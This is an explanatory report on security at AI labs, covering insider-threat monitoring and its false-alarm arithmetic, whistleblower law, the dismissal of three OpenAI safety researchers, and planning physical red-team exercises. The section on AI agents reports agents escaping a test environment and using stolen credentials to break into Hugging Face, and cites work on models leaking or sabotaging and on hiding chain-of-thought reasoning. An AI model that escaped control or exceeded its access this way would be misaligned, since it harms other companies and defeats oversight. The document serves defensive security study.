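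Monitoring software uses past records to build a baseline of normal behaviour for each person, and often for others in the same job. Suppose an engineer usually opens 30 documents a day from two projects, then one day opens 600 from five. The software raises an alert if the change exceeds a threshold the lab sets. A lower threshold catches more offenders but also flags more innocent people. The baseline can also mislead. An honest employee's behaviour may change overnight after a promotion and trigger a false alert, while someone who has been stealing since their first week may look normal because the theft is part of their baseline.

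A person then has to find out what happened. The engineer may have joined a new project or run a faulty program. At the Department of Energy, a central office analyses the data and refers cases to local groups that include specialists in human resources, personnel security, physical security, cybersecurity and counterintelligence. The department's intelligence office has the right to decide first whether a case involves counterintelligence. An AI lab could use a smaller version, in which an analyst sees only the alert and the relevant logs and needs a lawyer's approval to read any messages.

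The department requires monitoring of its classified and other national security systems, but monitors the rest of its systems only where feasible. A private lab has no such dividing line, so it must decide which systems justify watching staff closely. Agencies can also restrain the programme through their choice of who designs it. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises them to involve lawyers and officials responsible for privacy, civil liberties and whistleblower protection in the design.

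### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a lab of 5,000 people has five offenders, and its software flags 90 per cent of offenders and only 1 per cent of innocent employees in a year. The software will produce 4.5 correct alerts on average and about 50 false ones, because 4,995 of the employees are innocent. Only about 8 per cent of the alerts are correct, so a manager who treats an alert as proof of guilt will usually be wrong.

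As with suspicious visitors, requiring two signals can help. Suppose the second signal, perhaps an undisclosed outside job, has the same error rates as the first. The result depends on whether the signals are independent and how the lab combines them.

| Rule for raising an alert | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
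| Either of two independent signals | 4.95 | 99 | 5% |
| Both of two independent signals | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Both signals, where half the innocent people flagged by one are also flagged by the other | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |

The last row is more realistic for signals that come from the same activity. A researcher preparing a model for release may work at night, download far more than usual and contact unfamiliar teams, all for the same innocent reason. A lab gains more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as download logs and company registers, than by adding a third measure of computer use. Requiring both signals also means that the lab misses about one offender in five instead of one in ten.

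The period that the false alarm rate covers also matters. If the 1 per cent rate applied to each working day, the lab would get about 50 false alerts a day, or some 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. To keep the total to 50 a year, the lab would need software that flags each innocent person on only about one working day in 25,000. A lab buying such a system should ask how many alerts it will produce per week in a company of its size.

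### Tests on artificial and real data

Researchers have tested many published detection methods on artificial records from CERT. One widely used version contains 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 simulated employees, or 7 per cent. On these records, the software in the example above would flag 63 offenders and about nine innocent people, so 87 per cent of its alerts would be right, compared with 8 per cent at the lab. The difference comes entirely from the higher share of offenders in the CERT records.

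Results from real workplaces are scarcer, partly because companies rarely release records of what their employees do. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Ted Senator and colleagues, 2013) reports an unusually large test, which used two months of records from about 5,500 employees. A separate team had added simulated malicious activity to the records. The 50 most suspicious user-days (one person's activity on one day) contained 65 times as much of this activity as a random selection would have. The practical value of this large improvement depends on how rare real offences are. If one user-day in 10,000 were malicious, only 0.65 per cent of the flagged user-days would be malicious, even with a 65-fold improvement.

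The test is also old, and the added activity was simulated, so it doesn't show how well current software catches real spies. A lab can measure its own detection rate with an authorised exercise and its false alarm rate by counting the alerts that reviewers dismiss.

Investigators have an easier task once they know something has happened. OpenAI said its own AI models helped identify who had planted the recorder in its conference room. The search began with a device, a room and a likely date, which ruled out most employees. Its success is weak evidence that software could have picked the same person out of the whole staff before anyone found the device.

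### AI assistants and agents

AI systems inside a lab can carry information across compartment boundaries, because an assistant with access to all the code may answer a question with details the user has no permission to see. The simplest precaution is to give an assistant only the permissions of the person using it. AI agents, which act on their own for long periods, may also need to be treated as insiders. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that models with authorised access can leak, steal or sabotage as employees can, but that many official insider programmes cover only people. They recommend testing models for harmful behaviour, monitoring them continuously and limiting the damage they could do. They caution that behaviour seen in deliberately adversarial tests may not appear in normal use. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents escaped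 from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper still goes too far in calling the human and AI risks "functionally indistinguishable", because interviews, financial checks and the threat of prosecution work only on people, and a lab can inspect and shut down a model in ways it could never apply to an employee.

### Openness and dissent

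An employee who is worried about safety may behave much like a leaker. Both may read documents outside their own project, keep copies as evidence and contact outsiders through encrypted messages. Software that flags this behaviour can't distinguish between them. A reviewer may not be able to either, and may work for the executives whose decisions the employee is questioning.

Because of compartments, an employee may see one worrying result but lack the information needed to judge how serious it is. Asking another team for that information could look like an attempt to get around the rules. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect the lab to review papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. A reviewer could use that power to remove criticism as well as secrets.

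The safe reporting channel expected at ISL2 comes before most of these restrictions, which makes sense because without one, worried employees have a reason to take their concerns outside the lab. Contracts can also silence people who have left. In May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from promises not to criticise it, after reports that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

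### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

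The dispute grew out of an argument about model design. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, which lets people check how the models reach decisions. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni helped lead a paper that urged developers to preserve this ability. By August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide the reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

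Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt because OpenAI had let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had taken on Greenblatt as a contractor. The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, and Korbak has said he was their technical contact, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

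On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

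OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

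The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says managers told him he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels, and he replies that talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

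Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thought Wang had done wrong.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone can campaign sincerely for safety and still break a secrecy rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against its critics. The evidence that would settle the matter is private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi largely sides with the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but accepts that the company may have legal reasons for saying so little. OpenAI's record includes its April 2024 dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over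 an alleged leak. He says the document he shared with three outside researchers was harmless.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and they protect secrets if someone steals a phone. If 60 per cent of leakers and 50 per cent of honest researchers use them, finding them raises the odds of guilt by only a fifth. But they can also destroy the messages that would have cleared an innocent person. A lab can avoid this problem by giving staff an approved encrypted channel that keeps records, and by putting each permission to talk to an outsider in writing.

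In their letter, the three researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Anthropic excludes model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak, from what staff should share with METR. This is easier to follow than an unwritten rule, but a model's architecture may determine whether anyone can read its reasoning, so the exclusion applies to part of what worried the researchers.

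Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Wang fears that employees will not tell auditors what is really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both claims come from people with a grievance rather than from a survey. Still, when a lab dismisses someone without a public explanation, other employees cannot know which contacts are safe.

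### What whistleblower laws protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

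The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate. It does not list journalists or private organisations such as METR and Redwood. Balesni's talks with an executive are therefore closer to protected reports than his exchanges with Greenblatt, but he would still have to show reasonable grounds for believing that the danger was specific and substantial. A general argument for safer model designs might not meet that standard.

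Other American laws cover different cases:

- California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government or to their managers. It does not help if the conduct is dangerous but legal.
- The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other violation of law.
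- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which matters to Anthropic's staff now that its shares trade publicly.

California also limits when employers can demand access to personal messages, but allows them to request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI's requests to see the Signal chats may fall within that exception.

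EU and British law can protect some disclosures to the public, but the California AI law does not. The EU's whistleblower directive protects them if, for example, the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. Under British law, the disclosure must be reasonable, and the worker must usually have tried another route first. Neither gives employees a general right to discuss a lab's secrets with outside researchers.

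The California AI law also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and report to directors every quarter. Monitoring can defeat that anonymity, because ordinary logs may show who opened the reporting form and which files they read beforehand. A lab can reduce the risk by having an outside firm receive reports through a website that employees can reach from their own devices. Whoever investigates a report needs access to every compartment and should not answer to the security team or to the managers named in the report.

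## Planning and running a physical and personnel red-team exercise

A red-team exercise is an authorised simulated attack that imitates a chosen adversary and tests both a lab's defences and the people who run them. It is one way to find out whether people follow the lab's rules for visitors, compartments and departing staff. The testers are the red team, and the people who defend the lab without knowing about the exercise are the blue team. In a physical exercise, the blue team includes receptionists, escorts and researchers as well as security staff.

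### Audits, tabletop exercises and penetration tests

Other checks are cheaper but narrower. In an audit, someone compares the lab's practice with a written standard, for example by confirming that every entry in the visitor register names a host. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an imaginary one. In a penetration test, specialists look for weaknesses in a system and try to exploit them. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to red-team exercises in finance, says penetration tests give a detailed picture of technical weaknesses, often in a single system, but do not assess a full attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology.

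Suppose a lab forbids last-minute changes to its visitor list. An auditor finds the register complete, the head of security says at a tabletop exercise that she would send a substitute home, and a penetration test finds no fault in the door-control software. The receptionist may still let a substitute in because the chief executive is waiting upstairs. To find out, the lab has to put a receptionist in that position.

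The lab should usually run the easier checks first. If a tabletop exercise shows that nobody knows who is allowed to end a tour, the lab can fix that in an afternoon and save the red team for questions that discussion can't settle.

### What the testing frameworks require

Financial regulators have the most developed rules for such exercises. Under TIBER-EU, an outside company studies who might attack a bank and how, then writes attack scenarios, and the bank selects at least three. A red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. A test manager from a public authority follows the work and can refuse to recognise a badly run test, but the bank does not pass or fail.

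Preparation may last six months, intelligence work about four to six weeks, planning two or three weeks, and the closing stage 18 weeks or more. A bank that uses all the time allowed for preparation and closure needs at least 62 weeks for the whole exercise.

National authorities choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but EU law now makes similar tests compulsory for financial firms that authorities select. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, requires these tests at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity* explains. The European Commission (2025) based the detailed rules on TIBER-EU, but the law takes precedence where the two differ, as the ECB (2025) notes in its guide for large banks. The law calls these tests "threat-led penetration testing", although they are much closer to red-team exercises than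 to ordinary penetration tests.

The Bank of England's CBEST, which began in 2014, was the model for TIBER-EU. British supervisors ask important financial firms to take part, and they monitor each test. In CBEST, the "control group" is the few people in the tested organisation who know about the exercise and can stop it.

NIST SP 800-115, published by the US standards agency in 2008, is a technical guide that is not tied to any testing programme. It covers document reviews, network scans, penetration tests and social engineering, and includes a template for rules of engagement, the written limits of an exercise. It advises organisations to make sure guards can verify that a tester is genuine.

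| Framework | Main users | Compulsory? | Who knows in advance | Physical and social methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIBER-EU | Financial firms in the EU | Only where an authority requires it | Control team, testers, public authority | Allowed within written legal and ethical limits |
| DORA testing rules | Financial firms that authorities select | Yes | As in TIBER-EU | Follow TIBER-EU's method |
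| CBEST | Important British financial firms | At supervisors' request | Control group, testers, supervisors | Depend on the scope of each test |
| NIST SP 800-115 | Any organisation, especially US agencies | No | Management, and sometimes all staff | Covered briefly, with a warning to take care |

An AI lab can copy most of TIBER-EU's procedure, including the small control group, the written scope approved by top management, the log of every action and the joint review afterwards. But TIBER-EU tests functions whose failure would seriously harm a bank's finances or services, so its three scenarios must cover disruption and corrupted data as well as stolen information. A lab worried about espionage might devote all three scenarios to theft, since a spy would prefer not to disrupt the lab's systems.

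The framework also treats physical entry mainly as a way to reach the network or plant a device, but an intruder in an AI lab may be there to read what is on a whiteboard.

No public authority certifies red-team exercises at AI labs. A lab could ask an outside evaluator to act as test manager, with the right to say publicly that a test was unsound. Otherwise, the executives whose defences are being tested could also decide whether the test was sound.

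### Turning a threat model into a scenario

The lab first chooses one asset and one class of adversary from its threat model. These choices limit what the red team may spend and know. A small team can realistically imitate an OC2 professional opportunist, but nobody will pay to fully replicate an OC4 state operation.

The lab can make up some of the difference by giving the testers information. The ECB accepts this if an advanced attacker could clearly have learned the same facts with more time and no legal or ethical limits. For example, the lab might tell the testers which team works on a method and who usually hosts investors, because a patient state would find out both.

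The planners next choose a chain of attack vectors, preferably one that includes the largest gaps in the threat model. Each step in the chain should give somebody a chance to notice and act. Before the exercise, the planners write down who they expect to notice each step, what that person should do, and how soon the security team should hear about it. Without this list, the lab may count any sign of suspicion as a detection.

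The objective should be a harmless marker, which TIBER-EU calls a flag. A lab might write an invented project name on a whiteboard or store a decoy document containing a unique phrase. A tester who returns with the name or phrase has shown that a spy could have taken the real secret. Using the real secret would reveal it to the testers and make their notes worth stealing. The decoy must be somewhere no engineer will mistake it for a genuine result.

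An attack chain fails if any step fails, so many exercises would end before they tested the last defence. TIBER-EU solves this with "leg-ups". When the defenders block the testers, the control team records the block and gives the testers what they need to continue, such as a login or information. The control team is not allowed to hand over the flag or switch off a security control.

### The control group and the rules of engagement

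The control group needs the authority to stop the exercise and enough information to know when. The ECB wants some of the group's members at the top of the chain through which staff report incidents. They can then see what the defenders have noticed and prevent steps that a real attack would require, such as calling the police.

In an AI lab, the group might consist of an executive from outside the security department, a lawyer, someone from human resources and one senior security officer. Every extra member makes a leak more likely, so the group should be no larger than its work requires.

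The rules of engagement should settle at least these points:

- the buildings, rooms, people and dates in scope;
- permitted and forbidden methods, including pretexts;
- what testers may carry, photograph, record and keep;
- the conditions for pausing or stopping;
- who can confirm the testers' authority at any hour;
- who pays for damage and for the testers' legal defence.

TIBER-EU requires contracts that forbid blackmail, threats and bribes to employees, along with unauthorised destruction of equipment and disclosure of results. The test plan must also set ethical limits for social engineering and explain how testers will protect people's privacy. These bans leave untested some routes of attack that belong in any serious threat model. A lab can still examine its response to bribery or extortion in a tabletop exercise, without threatening anyone.

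### Who can authorise a test

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security company Coalfire Labs to test its defences. The work included five court buildings in the Des Moines area (Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff*). The Judicial Branch had authorised the testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, in writing (Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*). They say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that a state trooper found them at one building, checked their authority and let them carry on.

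Late on the night of 11 September, they set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse and waited for the police. By their account, six officers confirmed who they were and told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them arrested. Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

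Prosecutors charged both men with burglary and possession of burglary tools. The men say they faced up to seven years in prison and that the sheriff did not tell the magistrate the state had hired them. They spent about 20 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail (Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*). Prosecutors later reduced the charges to misdemeanours, then dropped them.

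DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff. According to the testers' lawyer, the defendants agreed on 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, to pay $600,000 (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The testers dropped the lawsuit in return for the money, so the settlement did not decide whether the Judicial Branch could authorise entry to a courthouse without the sheriff's agreement. The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised.

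Diaz calls the dispute a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch, and says the branch distanced itself from the testers after the arrests. Most details of that night come from the two men and their lawyer, who had reason to present the men's actions favourably. But nobody seems to dispute that the client had approved the work and that the sheriff thought this approval insufficient. The testers also say that Iowa later restricted such testing, so the dispute affected organisations that had no part in it.

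An AI lab can run into the same problem because it rarely controls every place where an attack could happen. Depending on the exercise, it may need consent from:

- the landlord of a leased office, and the landlord's guards' employer;
- other tenants, if testers will use shared areas;
- the operator of a rented data centre, and possibly its other clients;
- the owner of a conference venue and the organiser of the event;
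- the employers of cleaners, caterers and other contractors whom the testers will deceive.

A lab that is testing its receptionists gains little from surprising the police. It can tell a senior officer in confidence, as long as that officer belongs to the force that would answer an alarm at the building. In Iowa, the Judicial Branch wanted the courthouse test kept from law enforcement so that the result would be valid. A state trooper accepted the test at one site, but that did not help the testers with a county sheriff at another.

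Testers should carry a signed letter, but a guard must not rely on it alone, because a spy could carry a forged one. To verify the letter, the guard should call a number from the lab's own directory, and someone in the control group must answer it at any hour. The control group can test the number the night before the exercise.

### Running, stopping and reviewing the exercise

TIBER-EU requires weekly progress meetings and recommends daily contact during critical periods. A physical exercise that lasts one afternoon needs closer supervision, with a member of the control group in the building. Testers record the time and place of each action. Without this log, the security team can't tell the red team's activity from a real intruder's on the same day.

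The testers can keep up their pretext when someone asks a polite question, since answering it is part of the test. They should reveal themselves at once if anybody is frightened, uses force or starts to call the police. The control group should also stop the exercise if it uncovers a real intrusion. If the defenders identify the testers, the two teams can work through the remaining steps together, which TIBER-EU permits as a last resort.

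After the exercise, the testers remove every object they left behind, delete or return what they collected, and help the lab change any passwords they obtained. Under TIBER-EU, the red team has four weeks to write its report, which includes the methods that failed. Attackers and defenders must then meet within ten weeks for a "replay", in which they go through the events step by step. People forget conversations before computer logs are deleted, so a lab should interview escorts and receptionists the same day and hold the full replay later.

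TIBER-EU's remediation plan lists each weakness, its root cause, the proposed fix, the person responsible, the completion date and the risk of doing nothing. Full tests normally take place every three years, which is too long for a lab whose staff may double in that time. The lab can instead repeat just the failed steps within a few months, with visitors who use a different pretext, since staff may recognise the first one without having learned the rule.

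### A worked example: the investor delegation

Norrick is a fictional AI lab with 900 employees on three floors of a leased building. Its threat model includes a state-backed team at OC4 that wants a training method and might arrange a visit through a front company. Norrick has good login security and a written visitor policy, but has never tested the policy.

The executives approve an exercise in which four outside testers pose as investors. The testers use a fictitious firm because pretending to represent a real one could damage its reputation. They must read an invented project name from a whiteboard on the second floor and leave a plastic block in a meeting room. The block has no electronics and is labeled with the control group's telephone number.

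The finance director leads the control group, whose other members are the company's lawyer, the head of human resources and the deputy head of security. The deputy walks the route beforehand to remove real secrets, and stays in the building during the visit. The landlord's manager has consented in writing, and a senior officer at the local police station knows the date. The hosts, the receptionist, both escorts, the researchers and the cleaners do not know about the exercise.

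| Stage | What the testers do | Expected detection | Control group's decision if the defence works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, two weeks before | Ask for a tour on behalf of an unknown firm | Host checks the firm, finds no history and tells security | Record it, then let the finance director vouch for the firm |
| Arrival | Bring one person who is not on the list | Reception turns the substitute away | Continue with the other three |
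| Tour | Walk off in different directions | Escorts regroup the visitors or end the tour | Move those who remain to the meeting |
| Meeting | Ask three employees the same question about training | Employees give the prepared answer and report the question | Stop asking and continue to the last stage |
| Departure | Leave the block behind | Someone finds it in the evening room check and calls security | Collect it and begin the debrief |

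An employee might answer the question in the meeting truthfully, so the testers must interrupt as soon as anybody starts to give technical details. The attempt then counts as a success for the red team, even though nobody has heard the secret.

The deputy will stop the exercise in any of these circumstances:

- a fire alarm, an injury or a real security incident;
- a call to the police, physical force or visible distress;
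- a tester approaching the restricted research area;
- involvement of another tenant or a genuine visitor;
- an object or document that neither the testers nor the control group can account for.

When Norrick runs the exercise, a finance assistant discovers that the investors' firm is five weeks old and asks the finance director about it. He vouches for it, as planned, and the log records that she noticed the problem but did not contact security. On the day, the receptionist refuses to admit the substitute, but a vice-president who is late for the meeting comes downstairs and signs him in.

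During the tour, the four visitors go in three directions. The two escorts each follow one group, which leaves one tester alone for four minutes, long enough to read the project name. One escort realises that somebody is missing but does not think she is allowed to end an investor's tour. In the meeting, two employees give the prepared answer. A third begins to describe a failed training run, and the tester cuts him off by asking for coffee.

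Nobody does the evening room check. A cleaner finds the block the same night and hands it to the landlord's guard, who puts it in a lost property box. Norrick's security team hears about it two days later.

The debrief shows that someone noticed something odd at every stage, including one of the employees in the meeting, who thought the question strange. But only the block reached the security team, so the team could not connect the warnings while the visitors were in the building. It would have been a mistake for the lab to conclude that its staff were inattentive and order another training course.

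| Finding | Cause | Change | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the firm went no further than finance | The visit form does not ask who checked the visitor | Security must approve first-time investors | Request from an unknown supplier |
| A vice-president overruled reception | The policy does not say who may make exceptions | Only the duty security officer may approve a substitute | Late substitution in a different kind of delegation |
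| A visitor was alone near a whiteboard | Two escorts could not cover three groups, and did not know they could end a tour | Hold investor meetings beside reception; give escorts written authority | Request to see the research floor |
| An employee discussed a failed run | The prepared answer covered current methods but not failures | Extend the answer and brief every participant | New question about abandoned work |
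| The block went to lost property | Nobody made the room check, and cleaners had no contact at the lab | Assign the check; give contractors a number to call | Another inert object in a different room |

The finance director is responsible for the first change, and the head of security is responsible for the rest. Three months later, different testers pose as officials from a fictitious regional development agency. They repeat only the steps that failed.

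### A shorter example: the consenting insider

A lab learns little from a visitor exercise about employees who misuse their own access. To test for such misuse, Norrick uses a volunteer engineer who agrees to behave like a thief for 60 days. TIBER-EU normally favours outside testers, partly because internal ones already know what the organisation can detect. Here that knowledge makes the test more realistic, since a malicious engineer would have it too.

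The engineer's manager must not ask her to take part, because she might not feel free to refuse. The lawyer explains the risks, and she signs a consent form that lets her withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Before the exercise begins, the lawyer seals a dated letter describing her role. Human resources promises to remove anything about the exercise from her record.

Her three tasks are to ask for access to a compartment she doesn't need, open decoy files in it, and leave an inert recorder in a conference room. The last task resembles the allegation against Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. Norrick expects the compartment's owner to refuse her request, the monitoring software to flag the files, and a room sweep to find the device. If the owner refuses, the control group records the refusal and grants access anyway.

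The length of the exercise depends on the slowest of these checks. Norrick sweeps its rooms every 30 days. Suppose each sweep has a 50 per cent chance of finding the device. If the engineer plants it at a random time and removes it three weeks later, the chance of discovery is only 35 per cent, because there is a 30 per cent chance that no sweep happens while it is there. If she plants it on the first day and leaves it for the full 60 days, there will be two sweeps and the chance rises to 75 per cent.

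The control group stops the exercise if investigators suspect another employee, prepare to confront the volunteer, ask to search anyone's phone, or contact the police. It would be wrong to read an innocent colleague's private messages because of an incident the lab invented. The volunteer may not ask friends to break rules for her, because they have not agreed to be tested and might later feel used.

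In this case, the compartment's owner approves the request in four minutes without asking for a reason. The software flags the files on day 19, but an analyst closes the alert because the engineer has a good record. The second sweep finds the recorder. Norrick decides that every request for access must name a project, and that an analyst must speak to the project's leader before closing this kind of alert. It then repeats those two steps with another volunteer.

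### Deceiving staff fairly

The best argument for deceiving staff is that if they know the date of an exercise, it mostly measures how they behave when they expect a test. But staff who trusted a tester posing as a friendly visitor may feel foolish afterwards, and they may become colder towards real guests or less willing to trust their employer. A lab can reduce this harm by telling all staff that it runs such exercises and what the testers will never do, without giving dates. The German university in Czybik and colleagues' phishing study gave its staff this kind of notice.

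Some pretexts should be off limits even if a real spy would use them. A tester should not befriend an employee through their child, invent a medical emergency or begin a romance. Telling the employee afterwards that it was a test does not undo the harm, because they have already confided in someone or worried about a relative. Threatening a foreign employee's family in their home country would be cruel, and choosing targets by nationality could also be unlawful.

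An AI lab's list of banned pretexts should include posing as a journalist, lawyer, safety evaluator or whistleblower organisation. After OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, employees could easily mistake a fake message from an outside safety group for a loyalty test. Some would then ignore the genuine channels, which both the lab and the public need.

These limits make an exercise easier for the lab than a real attack because, as the ECB acknowledges, criminals and spies are free of the ethical and legal constraints that bind testers. A lab can prepare for the forbidden approaches in other ways. Mint reports that OpenAI's training sessions cover romantic approaches and the spy at the playground. A lab can also ask a volunteer to tell security that a new partner keeps asking about work, and see whether the officer who takes the report is discreet and helpful. This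 tests the part of the defence the lab controls without feigning romantic interest in anyone.

Privacy problems begin before the testers reach the building. TIBER-EU lists possible preparations, including collecting public information about employees, obtaining their account details and sending people into the organisation under false identities. It calls for a legal analysis of these activities, since an employer's consent does not settle every question about its employees' rights. A lab can limit the search to employees' work, forbid testers to look at employees' families or private accounts, and delete the results after the debrief. In California, recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent, so testers there should take notes instead. European labs will usually need to assess the privacy risks in advance and may have to consult employee representatives.

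NIST SP 800-115 says that organisations should use the results of social engineering tests to improve security, not to single out individuals. Leaving out names may not protect the receptionist, because everyone at Norrick knows who was at reception that day. The control group should speak to her before it circulates the report, and tell her that she applied the rule correctly. The lab should promise in advance that nobody will lose pay or promotion for being deceived, with a written exception for any real crimes the exercise uncovers. The promise covers the vice-president too, but the report still has to say that a senior manager overruled reception. If Norrick left that out to spare him embarrassment, it would probably send the receptionist on a course and leave the weakness in place.

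## What exercise results can and cannot show

In the investor exercise at Norrick, the fictional lab, the testers read the invented project name and left their block in a meeting room. If the lab records only pass or fail, this counts as a fail. An exercise in which the testers walked around all afternoon and nobody noticed anything odd would also count as a fail. The two failures would need quite different fixes, so a lab needs to record results in more detail.

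### Five useful measures

| Measure | What it records | Norrick's result |
|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | How far the testers got before somebody stopped them | All five stages |
| Time to detection | How long it took the security team to hear of a hostile step | Two days after the testers left the block |
| Time to response | How long the security team then took to contain the intrusion | Nothing left to contain, because the visitors had gone |
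| Reporting share | How many of the people who noticed something told security | One of five observations reached the security team |
| Retest result | Whether new testers can still exploit a weakness after the lab has fixed it | Suppose four of the five changes hold |

A lab should compare its time to detection with the time an adversary needs. Norrick's visitors needed one afternoon, and a thief copying a terabyte of weights over the network could finish within a day. A warning after two days would come too late to stop either.

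Average detection times are misleading if they leave out the intrusions the lab never detected. Suppose a lab runs ten exercises, detects six of the intrusions after an average of two hours, and never detects the other four. The two-hour average excludes the four worst results. A better measure is the share of intrusions detected within a fixed period, which here is six out of ten within a day.

Test records from the US Federal Protective Service, whose contract guards screen visitors at about 2,500 government facilities, show that pass-or-fail results can be unreliable. *Federal Protective Service* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the service's staff had recorded similar outcomes as a pass in some tests and a fail in others. Staff also gave "human factor" as the cause in more than 80 per cent of cases, although the written descriptions of several of these pointed to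 faulty equipment, or to a guard who found the item but told nobody. Some guards who had missed imitation bombs were then trained to search sensitive areas of the body.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, classifies failures in more detail. Its testers record whether a screener did not know the procedure, performed it badly, or did not think it important. A lab would need at least one more category, for staff who think they lack the authority to act. Norrick's escort knew a visitor was missing and took it seriously, but thought she was not allowed to end the tour.

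### How much a few attempts can prove

Suppose testers try 20 times to get past reception and fail every time. If their true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 14 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the lab can say only that the true success rate is below about 14 per cent. The lab would need 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5 per cent and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. The staff would surely learn about the exercise long before the 299th attempt.

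An adversary with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20). A red team with the same chance per attempt would have a 36 per cent chance of failing all 20 times, and the lab might then conclude that its reception was secure.

Several weak defences can work well together. If an intruder must pass four stages and each has a 30 per cent chance of detecting them, 24 per cent of intrusions go undetected (0.7^4). Raising the chance at every stage to 50 per cent would reduce this to about 6 per cent.

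Labs also need to repeat their retests. If a receptionist still admits half of all late substitutes after the lab changes its policy, a single retest has an even chance of making the change look successful. At that rate, five retests in a row would all succeed by luck only about 3 per cent of the time.

### Where independence fails

These calculations assume that each attempt or stage is independent of the others, which is often false in practice. Twenty attempts on the same receptionist in one afternoon are closer to one independent attempt than to 20. Suppose testers make five attempts at each of four buildings, and results within a building have a correlation of 0.5. The 20 attempts are then equivalent to only about seven independent ones (20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). If all 20 fail, the true success rate could still be about 36 per cent.

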